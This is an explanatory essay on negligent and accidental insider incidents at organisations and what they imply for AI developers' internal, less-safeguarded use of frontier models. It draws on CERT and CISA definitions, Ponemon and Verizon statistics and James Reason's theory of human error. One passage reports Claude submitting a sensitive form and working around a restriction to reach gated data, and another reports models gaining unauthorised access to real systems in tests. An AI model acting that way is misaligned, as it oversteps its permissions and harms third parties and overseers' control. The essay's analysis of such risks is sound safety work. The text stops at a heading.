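# Negligent and accidental insider incidents, and what they mean for the internal use of frontier AI models

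## What are negligent and accidental insider incidents, and why do they matter for internal AI use?

An insider is an employee, contractor or partner with authorised access to an organisation's systems. Insider threats include spies and disgruntled staff, but also people who cause harm without meaning to, for example by sending a file to the wrong address, leaving a database open, or skipping a check that was slowing them down. Such an unintended incident is negligent if the person ignored a known rule or a reasonable standard of care, and accidental if they made an error that broke no rule they knew of. Both kinds matter at the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models. Staff there work with models that the public cannot yet use, often with fewer safeguards, and one defence of this practice is that the staff are trustworthy.

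In March 2026, anyone with some technical knowledge could retrieve close to 3,000 unpublished files belonging to Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, traced the exposure to the content management system (CMS) behind the company's website, which made every upload public unless somebody marked it private. Some of the files described an unreleased model that Anthropic called the most capable it had trained. A spokesperson blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said the drafts involved no customer data, core infrastructure or AI systems.

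The same files could have become public through four kinds of insider incident. In an accident, an employee uploads a draft without knowing that the system publishes by default. In a negligent incident, the employee knows the company's rule about marking drafts private but is in a hurry and ignores it. A malicious insider knowingly uses access to harm the organisation or to profit at its expense, for example by leaving the draft open so that a friend at a rival firm can copy it. A compromised insider is someone whose account or credentials an outsider has taken over. In this case, a thief with a stolen password changes the setting, and the employee may never notice. Anthropic's explanation excludes malice, but "human error" fits accident and negligence equally well.

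### The CERT and CISA definitions

Organisations that work on insider threat do not agree on what the term covers. A subcommittee of INSA (2015), the US Intelligence and National Security Alliance, noted that government and industry already had many definitions and that most of them left out some aspect of the threat. For harm by well-meaning people, the most detailed definition comes from the CERT team at Carnegie Mellon University, a research group on computer security. The team published it in 2013, and the CERT Insider Threat Team's *Unintentional Insider Threats* (2014) repeats it. An "unintentional insider threat" is a person who meets four conditions:

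1. The person is a current or former employee, contractor or business partner. Someone who left last month can still qualify.
2. The person has or had authorised access to the organisation's network, system or data. A burglar does not qualify, however clumsy.
3. The person acts, or fails to act, without malicious intent. An administrator who never gets round to installing a security update meets this condition by doing nothing.
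4. The person does harm, or makes serious harm later on substantially more likely. The harm can be to the confidentiality of the organisation's information and systems (secrets get out), to their integrity (data become unreliable) or to their availability (systems stop working).

The last condition also covers errors that have not yet hurt anyone. A shorter paper from the same project, also called *Unintentional Insider Threats*, gives the example of an employee who meant to email a confidential company forecast to her boss late at night, and learned the next morning that it had gone to a writer at the industry's largest trade magazine. The paper treats many such errors as near misses, because each reveals a way for data to leave the company that a malicious employee could also use.

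CERT later added "unwittingly" to the fourth condition to stress that the insider largely does not know or understand the effect of the action. It also widened the list of things at risk to include other assets, such as financial systems.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines insider threats more broadly. Its *Defining Insider Threats* covers the threat that an insider will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm an organisation's mission, people, facilities, information or systems. This includes spies, violent co-workers and people who mistype an email address. Negligent insiders, in CISA's terms, usually know the security rules but "choose to ignore them", for example by letting a stranger follow them through a secure door. Accidental insiders make a mistake. CISA has separate categories for malicious insiders, insiders who collude with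 an outsider, and contractors or vendors.

Most incidents fit these categories easily. An employee who falls for a phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into giving up a password or opening a harmful file, fits less well because an attacker does the damage. CERT still counts this employee as an unintentional insider, and that choice has a large effect on its figures because 44 of the 110 cases in its collection involved phishing or similar trickery. CISA likewise treats opening an infected attachment as an accident.

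It makes more sense to count this employee as compromised, at least when the question is whether good staff are enough. People who rely on trusted staff usually accept already that outsiders are a threat, so counting phishing cases as errors would inflate the case against them with incidents they never denied. In CERT's collection, which comes from public reports and is not a random sample, those cases would amount to 40%.

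Suppose an engineer wants to run an experiment tonight, faces a two-day wait for approval, and grants herself the permission. CERT's 2013 definition covers her. A footnote explains that people can knowingly break a rule without malicious intent, and gives the example of a guard who doesn't bother to check badges and so lets an arsonist into the building. The revised definition, which adds "unwittingly", still covers her if she had no idea that harm might follow. But if she knew that the permission would open the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to half the company, and judged the risk worth taking, then she wittingly raised the probability of harm. On a strict reading, the revised definition no longer covers her, even though she had no malicious intent.

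Under CISA's definitions, she is clearly negligent. But CISA also lists "noncompliance with maintenance or IT procedures" as a form of sabotage when the aim is to do harm, so the same actions can count as negligence or sabotage depending on her motive. An investigator has to work out that motive afterwards, partly from her own account, and she has every reason to call it a mistake. Any count of "negligent" and "malicious" incidents is therefore uncertain too.

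### What internal deployment is

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". It often precedes a public release. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Sometimes no release follows. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it does not plan to release a model it calls Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5. Model 2 has not gone through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release.

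Access to such a model varies, and outsiders know little about who has it. Stix and colleagues write that access could extend to the whole company, perhaps including contractors, or be limited to selected teams or a handful of leaders. They add that AI systems may also be users, when one model calls on another.

Internal uses of AI models range from answering an employee's questions to doing a colleague's job, which requires the model to have its own access to company systems. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code with permissions its user has granted, may need to read the company's source code, start jobs on its computing clusters and change files that other people depend on. Stix and colleagues consider it plausible that future internal systems will hold many such permissions at once, possibly including the power to alter their own training or oversight. When an agent has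 write access, an employee's careless instruction can change files rather than just produce a bad answer on a screen, as a careless question to a chatbot would.

Safeguards are often weaker inside the company than in its public products, for several reasons, some of them legitimate. Developers add many safeguards late, so a model may not have them yet when staff start using it. Researchers also have legitimate uses for "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Safeguards often reduce a model's capability, which creates pressure to loosen them for staff. Internal failures also pose less risk to the company's reputation, because the public may never learn of them.

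Stix and colleagues acknowledged in April 2025 that much of this was speculation, because companies published so little. Anthropic has since published some evidence about its own practice in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its generally released models come with classifiers, programs that monitor inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited cyber activity. People who test models for hacking ability get versions with those safeguards reduced, because the safeguards would interfere with the tests. The company is also building controls to keep its employees from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations", so it evidently considers that mistake possible. Some safeguards remain, though, as Anthropic has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most of its internal use of agents.

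### The trusted-insider argument

A developer that gives its staff a powerful model with fewer safeguards could defend the decision like this:

1. Only staff can reach the model.
2. The company has screened its staff, and they mean well.
3. Serious harm requires either ill will in the person who uses the model or an outsider who gets hold of it.
4. So the risk from internal deployment is low.

This argument has considerable merit. Many of the safeguards on a public model exist because its users are strangers. A company with millions of customers cannot tell which of the people asking about pathogens are students and which are planning attacks, so it blocks some requests from both. It knows much more about its own staff, who have contracts and managers. The filter that stops a would-be poisoner also stops the toxicologist on the safety team, and removing it for her adds little risk if she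 is who the company thinks she is. Allowing only well-meaning staff to use a model without these safeguards therefore does protect against deliberate misuse by the general public. The argument also allows for compromised insiders, but as a problem for the security department.

Negligent and accidental insider incidents do not include what a model does unprompted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Still, screening employees does not reduce this kind of risk, and the potential damage depends partly on which permissions an employee gave the model, perhaps by mistake.

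The first two premises can also be less true than they sound. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. A flag that the company intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people, and Anthropic says many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated threat actors it worries about.

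Even if all 50,000 people had been trustworthy, the flag would still have applied to traffic that Anthropic never meant it for, and the filters would still have been off. Better screening would not prevent such a gap, though it would change who might exploit it. Anthropic had a model check every message that people had sent during the period, and staff then read the 62 flagged conversations that neither its own teams nor deliberate safety testing explained. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and the company considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. Whether the episode meets CERT's fourth condition depends on whether one accepts that judgement.

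Error casts doubt only on the third premise. Under that premise, serious harm comes only from ill will or outsiders, and a well-meaning employee's mistake involves neither. Someone defending the argument could reply that people make mistakes constantly, and that most surveys find well-meaning employees behind more insider incidents than malicious ones, but that these mistakes may be small and disasters may require someone who intends harm. This is a fair reply, because the most frequent insider incidents aren't necessarily the most harmful. The exposure of files in March 2026 was embarrassing but, by Anthropic's account, did little damage.

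The reply uses the wrong test if it requires proof that errors do more harm than malice. The premise is that serious harm requires ill will or an outsider, so it is false if error alone can cause serious harm, even if malicious insiders cause worse. The remaining risk then depends on how often competent people make such errors and what the model can do when they happen. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were being tested without cyber safeguards on purpose, and somebody had left internet access open by mistake in an outside evaluator's test environment.

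## Do well-meaning employees cause more incidents than malicious ones?

Well-meaning employees probably cause about twice as many incidents as malicious ones. That ratio appears both in interviews with security staff and in a large pool of breach records. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is some evidence that the ratio is right. It is still uncertain, because it depends heavily on how a study classifies employees who knowingly break a rule to save time. Neither source gives separate figures for companies that build AI models.

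### Two counts of insider incidents

The best-known figures come from a series of interview studies that began in 2016. The seventh, Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), draws on interviews with 8,750 IT and security practitioners at 354 organisations, all of which had suffered at least one material insider incident. It covers 7,490 incidents, each of which damaged an organisation's core data, networks or systems. Negligent employees and contractors account for 53% of them and malicious insiders for 27%. The remaining 20% are credential thefts, which involve compromised insiders and so belong on neither side of the comparison.

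| | Negligent | Malicious | Credential theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents | 53% | 27% | 20% |
| Incidents per organisation per year | 13.8 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Average cost per incident | $747,107 | $742,125 | $842,462 |
| Annual cost per organisation | $10.3m | $4.7m | $4.5m |

The annual cost is simply the number of incidents multiplied by the cost of each. A negligent incident costs about as much as a malicious one on these figures, so negligence has the larger annual bill because it happens more often. (The institute's own summary at one point gives $4.7 million as the cost of a malicious incident. It is a yearly total per organisation, as Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* makes clear.)

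The 2026 incident counts are inconsistent. The three averages add up to 25.4 incidents per organisation, which matches the sponsor's press release, DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026). But 7,490 incidents across 354 organisations is only about 21 each. The institute's summary does not explain the difference of about 1,500 incidents. The figures in an earlier edition, Ponemon Institute's *Cost of Insider Threats* (2020), are consistent. Its 4,716 incidents at 204 organisations come to 23.1 each, and so do its three averages. The 2026 discrepancy hardly affects the comparison between negligent and malicious incidents. The percentages imply 2.0 negligent incidents for every malicious one, and the averages imply 2.2.

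The negligent share of incidents fell from 63% in the 2020 edition to 56% in the 2022 edition, according to IBM's *What are insider threats?*, and to 55% a year later, according to Security Magazine's *55% of insider threats come from a negligent or mistaken insider* (2023). Between the 2020 and 2026 editions, negligent incidents per organisation fell only slightly, from 14.5 to 13.8, while malicious incidents rose from 5.4 to 6.3 and credential thefts from 3.2 to 5.3. Most of the fall in the negligent share therefore reflects the growth in stolen logins rather than more careful staff. Excluding credential theft, negligence made up 73% of incidents in 2020 and still makes up about two thirds.

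Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* uses case records instead of interviews. Almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, law enforcement agencies and insurance brokers, send Verizon anonymised incidents, and its researchers sort these into patterns. The report covers more than 22,000 breaches, mostly from the year to October 2025. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if disclosure of data to an unauthorised person is confirmed, so a database left open for a month with no sign of access does not qualify.

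Two of the patterns consist almost entirely of acts by insiders. Miscellaneous Errors includes letters sent to the wrong patient, databases without access controls, and lost laptops. Privilege Misuse covers people who use their access for purposes or in ways their employer did not intend.

| Edition | Miscellaneous Errors | Privilege Misuse | Error breaches per misuse breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25% | 8% | 3.1 |
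| 2025 | 12% | 7% | 1.7 |
| 2026 | 8% | 3% | 2.7 |

Rounding can noticeably change a ratio between percentages this small. The 2026 edition also gives the underlying counts, 1,750 error breaches and 766 misuse breaches, which give a ratio of 2.3, close to the one from the interviews. Errors cause more breaches than misuse in all three editions, but the ratio is clearly not stable, since it moved from 3.1 to 1.7 in a single year.

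### Why errors are still a small share of all breaches

Out of every hundred breaches in the 2026 edition, about 88 involve an external actor and 12 an internal one. Roughly eight of those 12 are errors, three are misuse, and the rest fall under other patterns. Error is therefore the leading cause of insider breaches but causes only about 8% of all breaches.

The shares have also fallen fast, from 25% of breaches to 8% in two years for errors and from 18% to 12% in one year for internal actors. Staff are not necessarily making fewer mistakes. Verizon states that errors caused breaches slightly more often than in the previous year, in the same edition that shows their share falling from 12% to 8%. The number of error breaches probably rose a little while the total rose much faster. Verizon had recruited new contributors and stepped up its bulk collection of data on large extortion campaigns,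 espionage campaigns and ransomware gangs. It also warns that ransomware may be overrepresented because samples of it are easy to obtain.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a pool of 1,000 breaches contains 120 errors and 70 cases of misuse, and a new contributor adds 500 ransomware attacks. The share of errors falls from 12% to 8%, exactly as in the real data, even though there are still 120 errors. Misuse falls from 7% to 4.7%. The ratio of errors to misuse stays at 1.7, so it is a better guide to insiders than either share.

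Dilution can't explain all of the change, because it would shrink both shares in the same proportion. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, errors fell by half while misuse barely moved. Between 2025 and 2026, misuse fell further than the example predicts. Verizon attributes part of the drop in misuse to changes in who contributes data and in how well they can detect and report malicious insiders. The ratio of errors to misuse therefore depends partly on who contributes, and it would be a mistake to read a trend into three editions.

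Verizon also finds a "human element" in 62% of breaches, which it describes as a measure of unintentional human contributions. Employees' mistakes can't have caused most of these breaches, since internal actors of every kind appear in only 12% of all breaches. Among small and medium-sized businesses, external actors were behind every breach, and 45% of those breaches still had a human element. In these cases an outsider did the damage with unintended help from someone, typically a person who fell for a phishing message. Deception of this kind appears in 21% of all breaches. It and errors together still add up to well under 62%, and stolen passwords probably account for much of the rest. The figure can help a company decide whether to run phishing drills, but it doesn't help compare careless and malicious insiders, because it mostly counts breaches by outsiders.

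### Shortcuts that count as misuse

The most common motive for Privilege Misuse in the 2026 edition is convenience, at 60%, so the term does not necessarily imply malice. Financial gain follows at 33%, with espionage and grudges at 4% each. Verizon's example of a convenience case is an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home. This breaks the data-handling policy and causes a breach, but the employee only wanted to do their job.

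Under the definitions used here, that is a negligent incident, and counting such cases as negligent changes the comparison a great deal. If the 60% held for all 766 misuse breaches, about 460 would be shortcuts and about 306 would be possibly malicious. Well-meaning staff would then account for some 2,210 breaches, or about seven for every possibly malicious one.

The 60% figure may describe a small and unusual subset of the breaches, because the report's percentages leave out cases where the motive is unknown, and a neighbouring chart on the culprits' job roles uses only 89 of the 766 breaches. The motives also add up to more than 100%, so some people had several. Convenience was more common than in the previous year, and the researchers do not yet know whether this will last. Still, treating Privilege Misuse as a count of malicious insiders clearly overstates their number, though it is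 unclear by how much.

Ponemon Institute researchers classify incidents by whether the insider meant harm, while Verizon's coders classify them by whether the insider meant to do the act. The employee with the personal email account is therefore negligent under Ponemon's definition. Verizon's coders define an "error" as something a person did, or left undone, incorrectly or inadvertently, and they count a deliberate shortcut as misuse whatever its purpose. The engineer who grants herself a permission instead of waiting for approval would be negligent in Ponemon's study and a misuser in Verizon's. Both ratios are slightly above two, but this is partly a coincidence because they compare different things.

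Neither study separates negligence from accidents. In the interviews, the negligent category includes both people who ignore IT warnings and people who press the wrong button, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m*. The article names personal webmail, file-sharing sites and unapproved AI tools as the main causes of this category's cost. Some people who use these may not know the rule, but many surely do, so much of the category is probably deliberate rule-breaking. Accidents alone would outnumber malicious incidents only if they made up more than 46% of the negligent category (6.3 of the 13.8 incidents), and the published figures don't show whether they do.

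The breach records are better evidence on plain mistakes, because their error pattern leaves out most deliberate shortcuts. It contains 1,750 breaches, compared with 766 for all misuse and perhaps 306 for misuse without the convenience cases. Some of the 1,750 will still involve carelessness that a reasonable colleague would have avoided, such as leaving an unencrypted laptop on a train. But even if half of them did, the remaining 875 would outnumber all the misuse breaches.

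### What happens when reporting is compulsory

Most private companies have little reason to disclose an embarrassing mistake, while ransomware gangs advertise their victims. We should therefore expect voluntarily reported data to undercount mistakes, and the breakdown by industry suggests that it does.

In public administration, 44% of breaches involve an internal actor, compared with 5% in manufacturing and 1% in retail. Government employees could be causing far more breaches, or most of the breaches that retail employees cause could be missing from the database. Verizon gives some weight to both explanations. Government offices send an enormous amount of correspondence, which creates more chances to send something to the wrong address. They also often work under stricter rules than private firms, and have to report more types of incident in more detail.

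Errors are the second most common pattern in this sector, and misuse is third, nearly tied with deception by outsiders. So errors still outnumber misuse where insiders' misdeeds are most likely to come to light. This evidence is weaker than a complete register of breaches would be, because few contributors supply the government cases and the researchers warn that the smaller sample is more prone to bias.

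Those few contributors also strongly affect the overall figures. Public administration accounts for about 11% of the breaches in the 2026 edition, but roughly 40% of those with an internal actor (44% of 2,410 breaches, against 12% of about 22,300 overall). The ratio of 2.3 therefore depends considerably on government offices, and it could be quite different next year if two or three agencies stopped sharing their records.

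Errors have also been among the three most common patterns in healthcare in every edition since 2014, and the most common error is sending information to the wrong recipient. Hospitals also send many letters, and the law in many countries requires them to disclose when one goes to the wrong person.

### Could hidden malice reverse the ratio?

There are several reasons to distrust these figures, and some are more damaging than others.

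The sponsor's conflict of interest is the most obvious problem. DTEX sells software for detecting insider risk, and on its download page for Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026) it claims that the return on managing such risk is "Now Proven". IBM and ObserveIT, which paid for the 2020 edition, also sell security products. These sponsors benefit from large totals, and from findings such as the $8.2 million a year that organisations with an insider-risk programme supposedly avoid losing. It is much harder to see what they gain from a high ratio of negligence to malice, since their products address both. The conflict of interest is therefore a good reason to doubt the dollar figures but a weak one to doubt the ratio. Verizon thanks three DTEX employees among its research partners, so its breach records are not a wholly independent check, although the incidents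 come from many other organisations.

Every organisation interviewed had suffered an insider incident, so the average of 25 incidents a year (or 21) doesn't show how many a typical organisation suffers. The comparison between negligence and malice is less affected, because an incident of either kind could qualify an organisation for the sample. The 2020 edition acknowledges other limits. The Ponemon Institute did not draw a statistical sample, so its results have no margins of error. Interviewees estimated costs by marking a point on a line, and the researchers scaled up four weeks of costs to a full year. They also believed that their sample leaned towards organisations with mature security programmes. Such organisations probably catch more malicious insiders than others do, which would mean that the sample, if anything, understates how much more common negligent incidents are.

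Undetected malice is a more serious problem, because a thief tries to avoid notice, whereas someone who has emailed a spreadsheet to the wrong client often finds out within the hour. In *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks*, Ponemon (2026) considers malicious insiders harder to detect than outside attackers. Verizon similarly points out that they use access their employer gave them, so their activity looks like work. Verizon's records include numerous breaches uncovered by reviewing what people with sensitive access did before they resigned, which suggests that employers without such a review miss many.

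The recorded ratio of negligent to malicious incidents is the true ratio multiplied by the detection rate for negligence and divided by the detection rate for malice. With a recorded ratio of 2.2, the true numbers would be equal if the detection rate for negligence were 2.2 times the rate for malice, for example 80% and 36%. A gap of that size is plausible. If negligence were always easy to spot, the two-to-one finding would be seriously in doubt.

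But much negligence also goes unnoticed or unrecorded. The recipient of a misdirected email may delete it, and the sender may not report the mistake. Security researchers discover most of the misconfigured databases in the breach records, and the ones they miss aren't counted. When an employee loses a laptop, the company often can't tell whether anyone read what was on it, so the case doesn't count as a breach. In the 2026 edition, only 88 of 525 incidents involving lost or stolen equipment counted as breaches.

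The same report's monitoring data give an idea of how many incidents fall below the threshold. Software that monitors data leaving company systems logged almost 4.3 million suspect events by non-malicious insiders, about 2,400 for each error in the breach count. Use of unapproved AI services was the third most common type, and staff sent source code to outside AI tools more often than any other material. Few of these events will have hurt anyone, but they show that the number of incidents by well-meaning staff depends almost entirely on how much harm an event must cause to be counted. With a low threshold, malicious insiders could not cause as many. Hidden errors are therefore probably more numerous than hidden thefts, though this is a judgement, since nobody has measured either.

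Investigators may also record malice as error, since they depend partly on the culprit's own account. For malicious incidents to equal negligent ones, 27% of the incidents recorded as negligent in the interviews would have to be malicious, and 28% of those in the breach records. Malice might account for that share of some types of error, most plausibly misconfigured storage. That is hard to believe of the whole category, which includes letters put in the wrong envelope and laptops left in taxis. The known misclassification also inflates the count of malicious incidents, not negligent ones, because the convenience cases are counted as misuse.

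It is fairly certain that well-meaning insiders cause more recorded incidents than malicious ones, and likely that they cause more incidents overall, including unrecorded ones. The exact ratio is close to meaningless, because a change in definition can move it from two to seven.

### Why the ratio may not hold at AI developers

None of these figures is specific to companies that build AI models. The nearest category in the breach records is the information sector, where internal actors appear in 11% of 1,099 breaches and errors are not among the three most common patterns. Some AI developers might instead fall under professional services, where the internal share is 3%. Both categories also include businesses that have little in common with AI developers.

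Personal data were involved in 98% of the errors in the sample, compared with 60% of misuse breaches. This probably reflects disclosure laws as much as human nature, because such laws generally require a company to report the loss of its customers' details but rarely the loss of its own secrets. A lab that left a training recipe on a public server could fix the setting and tell nobody. Without a journalist, the public might never have heard of the files that Anthropic exposed in March 2026. An AI company also doesn't mail large numbers of medical letters, so it presumably makes fewer of the errors that dominate the count.

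The rate of malicious incidents could also differ at frontier developers. Model weights are more valuable to a thief than most office files, and foreign governments have tried to place people inside technology firms. Verizon notes in its chronology of 2025 that Amazon blocked more than 1,800 attempts by North Korean workers to get remote jobs at the company. A frontier developer may attract more such attempts per employee than a hospital or a tax office, which would lower the ratio of negligent to malicious incidents. The size of the effect depends on how many attempts succeed, which outsiders don't know.

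Breach statistics also record what happened to the victim's data, so they can miss errors with powerful models that harm organisations other than the one that made the error. After the misconfigured tests that Anthropic reported in July 2026, each organisation whose systems the models entered would probably have logged an intrusion by an outsider. No one would have counted the mistake that allowed it as an insider error.

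## Why do competent, well-meaning people make errors?

Competent people make errors mainly because skilled work relies on habit, memory and rules of thumb, which save a lot of effort but occasionally fail. The best-known account of these errors is by the British psychologist James Reason, who published *Human Error* in 1990. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of his work, Reason became interested in the subject in the early 1970s, when his cat came to the kitchen door howling for food while he was making tea. He spooned cat food into the open teapot. He knew how to do both tasks, but they were similar and he was doing them at the same time.

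James Reason defined an error as a planned sequence of mental or physical activities that fails to achieve its intended outcome for reasons other than chance. In a slip, the person has the right plan but carries it out wrongly. In a lapse, the person forgets a step. In a mistake, the person does what they planned, but the plan is wrong. Reason added violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. He included sabotage among them, but a saboteur is a malicious insider, so "violation" here means only deliberate rule-breaking without intent to harm. Violations lead to negligent incidents. Slips, lapses and mistakes usually lead to accidental ones, unless the person failed to take reasonable care.

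### Skills, rules and knowledge

Reason took part of his explanation from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how people run complex industrial plants. Rasmussen (1983), in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, distinguished three levels of performance:

- At the skill-based level, a person forms an intention and the action then runs without conscious control, as in handwriting or cycling. People usually can't explain how they do it.
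- At the rule-based level, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, which may come from experience, a colleague or a manual. People can usually state the rule.
- At the knowledge-based level, the situation is unfamiliar and no stored rule fits. The person has to set an explicit goal, think through how the system works, and test possible plans mentally or by trial and error.

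An engineer at an AI company may use all three levels in a morning. She types a familiar command, follows her team's checklist for starting a training run, and then tries to work out why the run is failing in a way nobody has seen before. With practice, more of her work moves down to the rule-based and skill-based levels. This makes her faster and frees her attention for other things, but she also consciously checks fewer of her actions.

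Moving back up is hard when something unusual happens. Rasmussen illustrates this with testimony that operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant gave to the US Congress after the 1979 accident. One operator had interpreted a gauge based on the emergency procedure, which covered only the failures that the plant's designers had anticipated. Another recalled that the crew was still trying to work out which procedure to follow, although none existed for what was happening.

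### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Slips happen when a person doesn't pay attention at a point where an automatic routine requires it. If two routines start the same way and the person is thinking about something else when the routines diverge, the more practised one tends to take over. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* reproduces Reason's list of triggers, which includes distraction by something more urgent, confusion between things that look alike, and interference between simultaneous actions.

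An engineer might try to share an unreleased model with her company's internal test team by typing the first few letters of the team's name and pressing Enter, as she does many times a day. If the software fills in the name of an outside contractor's team that starts with the same letters, she shares the model with the contractor. Expertise does little to prevent this slip, because it happens when someone knows a task well enough to do it without checking. A newcomer might have stopped to read the name, though newcomers make plenty of other errors.

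Lapses happen when people forget to do something they intended to do. Interruptions often cause them, as do long delays between deciding to act and acting. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) cites studies of nuclear plants in which omitted actions were the largest category of human problems.

In a hypothetical lapse, an engineer turns off a model's output filter to look for a bug, intending to turn it back on afterwards. A colleague messages him about a crashed training run, and he spends an hour on it, then goes home. The filter stays off, and his screen shows no reminder. Experience is unlikely to help much, since senior people probably get interrupted more than junior ones. Making the filter turn back on automatically after an hour would be more useful than advising people to concentrate.

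Mistakes can be rule-based or knowledge-based. In a rule-based mistake, the person often applies a good rule to a case where it doesn't hold, typically the first exception to something that has always worked. In a knowledge-based mistake, the person reasons about an unfamiliar situation but misunderstands part of it. Too much information at once can trigger either kind.

Suppose an engineer saves confidential test results in a folder labelled "internal". On every previous system he has used, that label meant "employees only", but on this one it includes outside vendors. He has done exactly what he intended, so he has no reason to check. Reason, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, considers mistakes much harder to detect than slips. They can go unnoticed for long periods, partly because the right plan is not always obvious.

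Expertise helps prevent mistakes more than slips or lapses, because experts know more rules and understand the system better. But people rarely doubt a rule that has worked many times. Expertise is also scarce at the frontier of AI development, where staff may be working with a model that did not exist a month ago.

*Understanding adverse events* (Reason, 1995) attributes errors to problems in handling information and violations to motivation. Someone who breaks a rule usually knows it but thinks following it isn't worth the trouble, often because the equipment is unsuitable or the deadline is too tight. Experience may well make violations more likely, since senior staff are more confident that they know which rules matter. In a hypothetical case, an engineer pastes an access token (a string of characters that lets anyone who has it use a service as the token's owner) into a document her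 whole team can read, because a colleague needs it tonight and the approved way to share it takes a day. Retraining won't help if she already knows the rule, but a faster way to share tokens might.

None of these people is generally careless. Reason writes in *Human error* (2000) that it is "often the best people who make the worst mistakes". He gives no figures, but the claim is plausible, if only because organisations tend to give their best people the most consequential work. He also cites a study of aviation maintenance that classed about 90% of quality lapses as blameless.

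Dismissing everyone who made a serious error last year would probably do little to reduce next year's errors. Psychologists have looked for an accident-prone personality, but according to Reason they found little evidence of one. Some people did have more accidents than others in a given period, but they were not the same people for long.

### Latent conditions and layers of defence

How much harm an error does depends largely on decisions other people made earlier. The engineer who shared a model with the wrong team could not have done any damage if the system had blocked the sending of unreleased models to outsiders. Reason calls such weaknesses latent conditions. Designers, managers and people who write procedures introduce them, and they can lie dormant for years. Some, such as time pressure and understaffing, make errors more likely. Others, such as unreliable alarms and unworkable procedures,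 weaken the defences that should contain an error.

The decision behind a latent condition may have been sensible at the time. The public-by-default setting that exposed Anthropic's drafts was presumably convenient for a company that publishes most of what it uploads, and became dangerous only when staff started uploading secret files too.

In Reason's Swiss cheese model, each slice is a defence, such as a permission system, a colleague's review or an automatic alarm, and each has holes that open, close and move around. Harm usually occurs only when the holes in many slices line up. If three defences each miss one error in ten, only one error in a thousand gets past all of them, provided that they don't share a weakness. A latent condition is a hole that stays open, so an error that would otherwise have to get past three defences to cause harm may have to get past only two.

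There is some evidence from nuclear power that latent conditions matter more than the errors of people at the controls. Reason describes an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, that identified 387 root causes of 180 significant events. Human performance problems made up 52% of these causes. Of these problems, 43% were deficient procedures or documentation and only 16% were failures to follow procedures. Reason estimates that operators initiated about 8% of all root causes. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US nuclear regulator by Kelly and Boring (2009), lists the errors that contributed to 37 other events at nuclear plants. Its figures add up to more than four latent errors for every active error (an unsafe act that directly triggers an accident).

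These counts partly reflect how investigators work. Larouzee and Le Coze note that deeper investigations focus more on latent conditions, and there is always an earlier decision to examine. Investigators who expect to find organisational causes will probably find some. The figures are better evidence that latent conditions are common than they are for any particular ratio of latent conditions to active errors.

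### How a shortcut becomes normal

A violation can turn into a latent condition if a whole team adopts it. Suppose a company requires a second engineer to review every change to access permissions, and reviews take two days. Someone skips the review in an emergency and nothing bad happens. Soon people skip it for small changes too, and new recruits learn that this is how the team works, even though nobody decided to abolish the rule.

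Experience does little to discourage people from skipping checks, because skipping one usually has no visible consequences. Suppose the review would catch a serious problem in one change out of 500. An engineer who skips it 100 times has an 82% chance (0.998^100) of never seeing anything go wrong, and she saves two days each time. Reason makes a similar point about managers. Spending on production has fairly certain results and brings quick, clear feedback, whereas feedback about safety is intermittent and often deceptive, and may become compelling only after a major accident.

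The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of drift "the normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. After earlier flights, engineers found that hot gas had damaged some of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for such damage, but the engineers analysed it, concluded that the seals had enough margin, and classed the problem as an acceptable risk. Each safe return made further damage easier to accept. The evening before the launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer warned about the cold weather but could not prove that a launch would be unsafe, and managers went ahead. In Reason's terms, the cold was a local trigger that combined with weaknesses already in the system.

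Vaughan concluded that NASA managers had largely followed safety rules before the Challenger disaster, and that the standard of acceptable damage had shifted one approved step at a time. She had expected to find that they knowingly broke the rules. For an organisation that relies on good staff and clear rules, this gradual shift is more troubling than routine violations, because an audit that looked only for rule-breaking would have missed most of the problem. An AI company could drift in the same way if it granted a series of reasonable exceptions to its safeguards and treated each one as the baseline for the next.

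### How often careful people make errors

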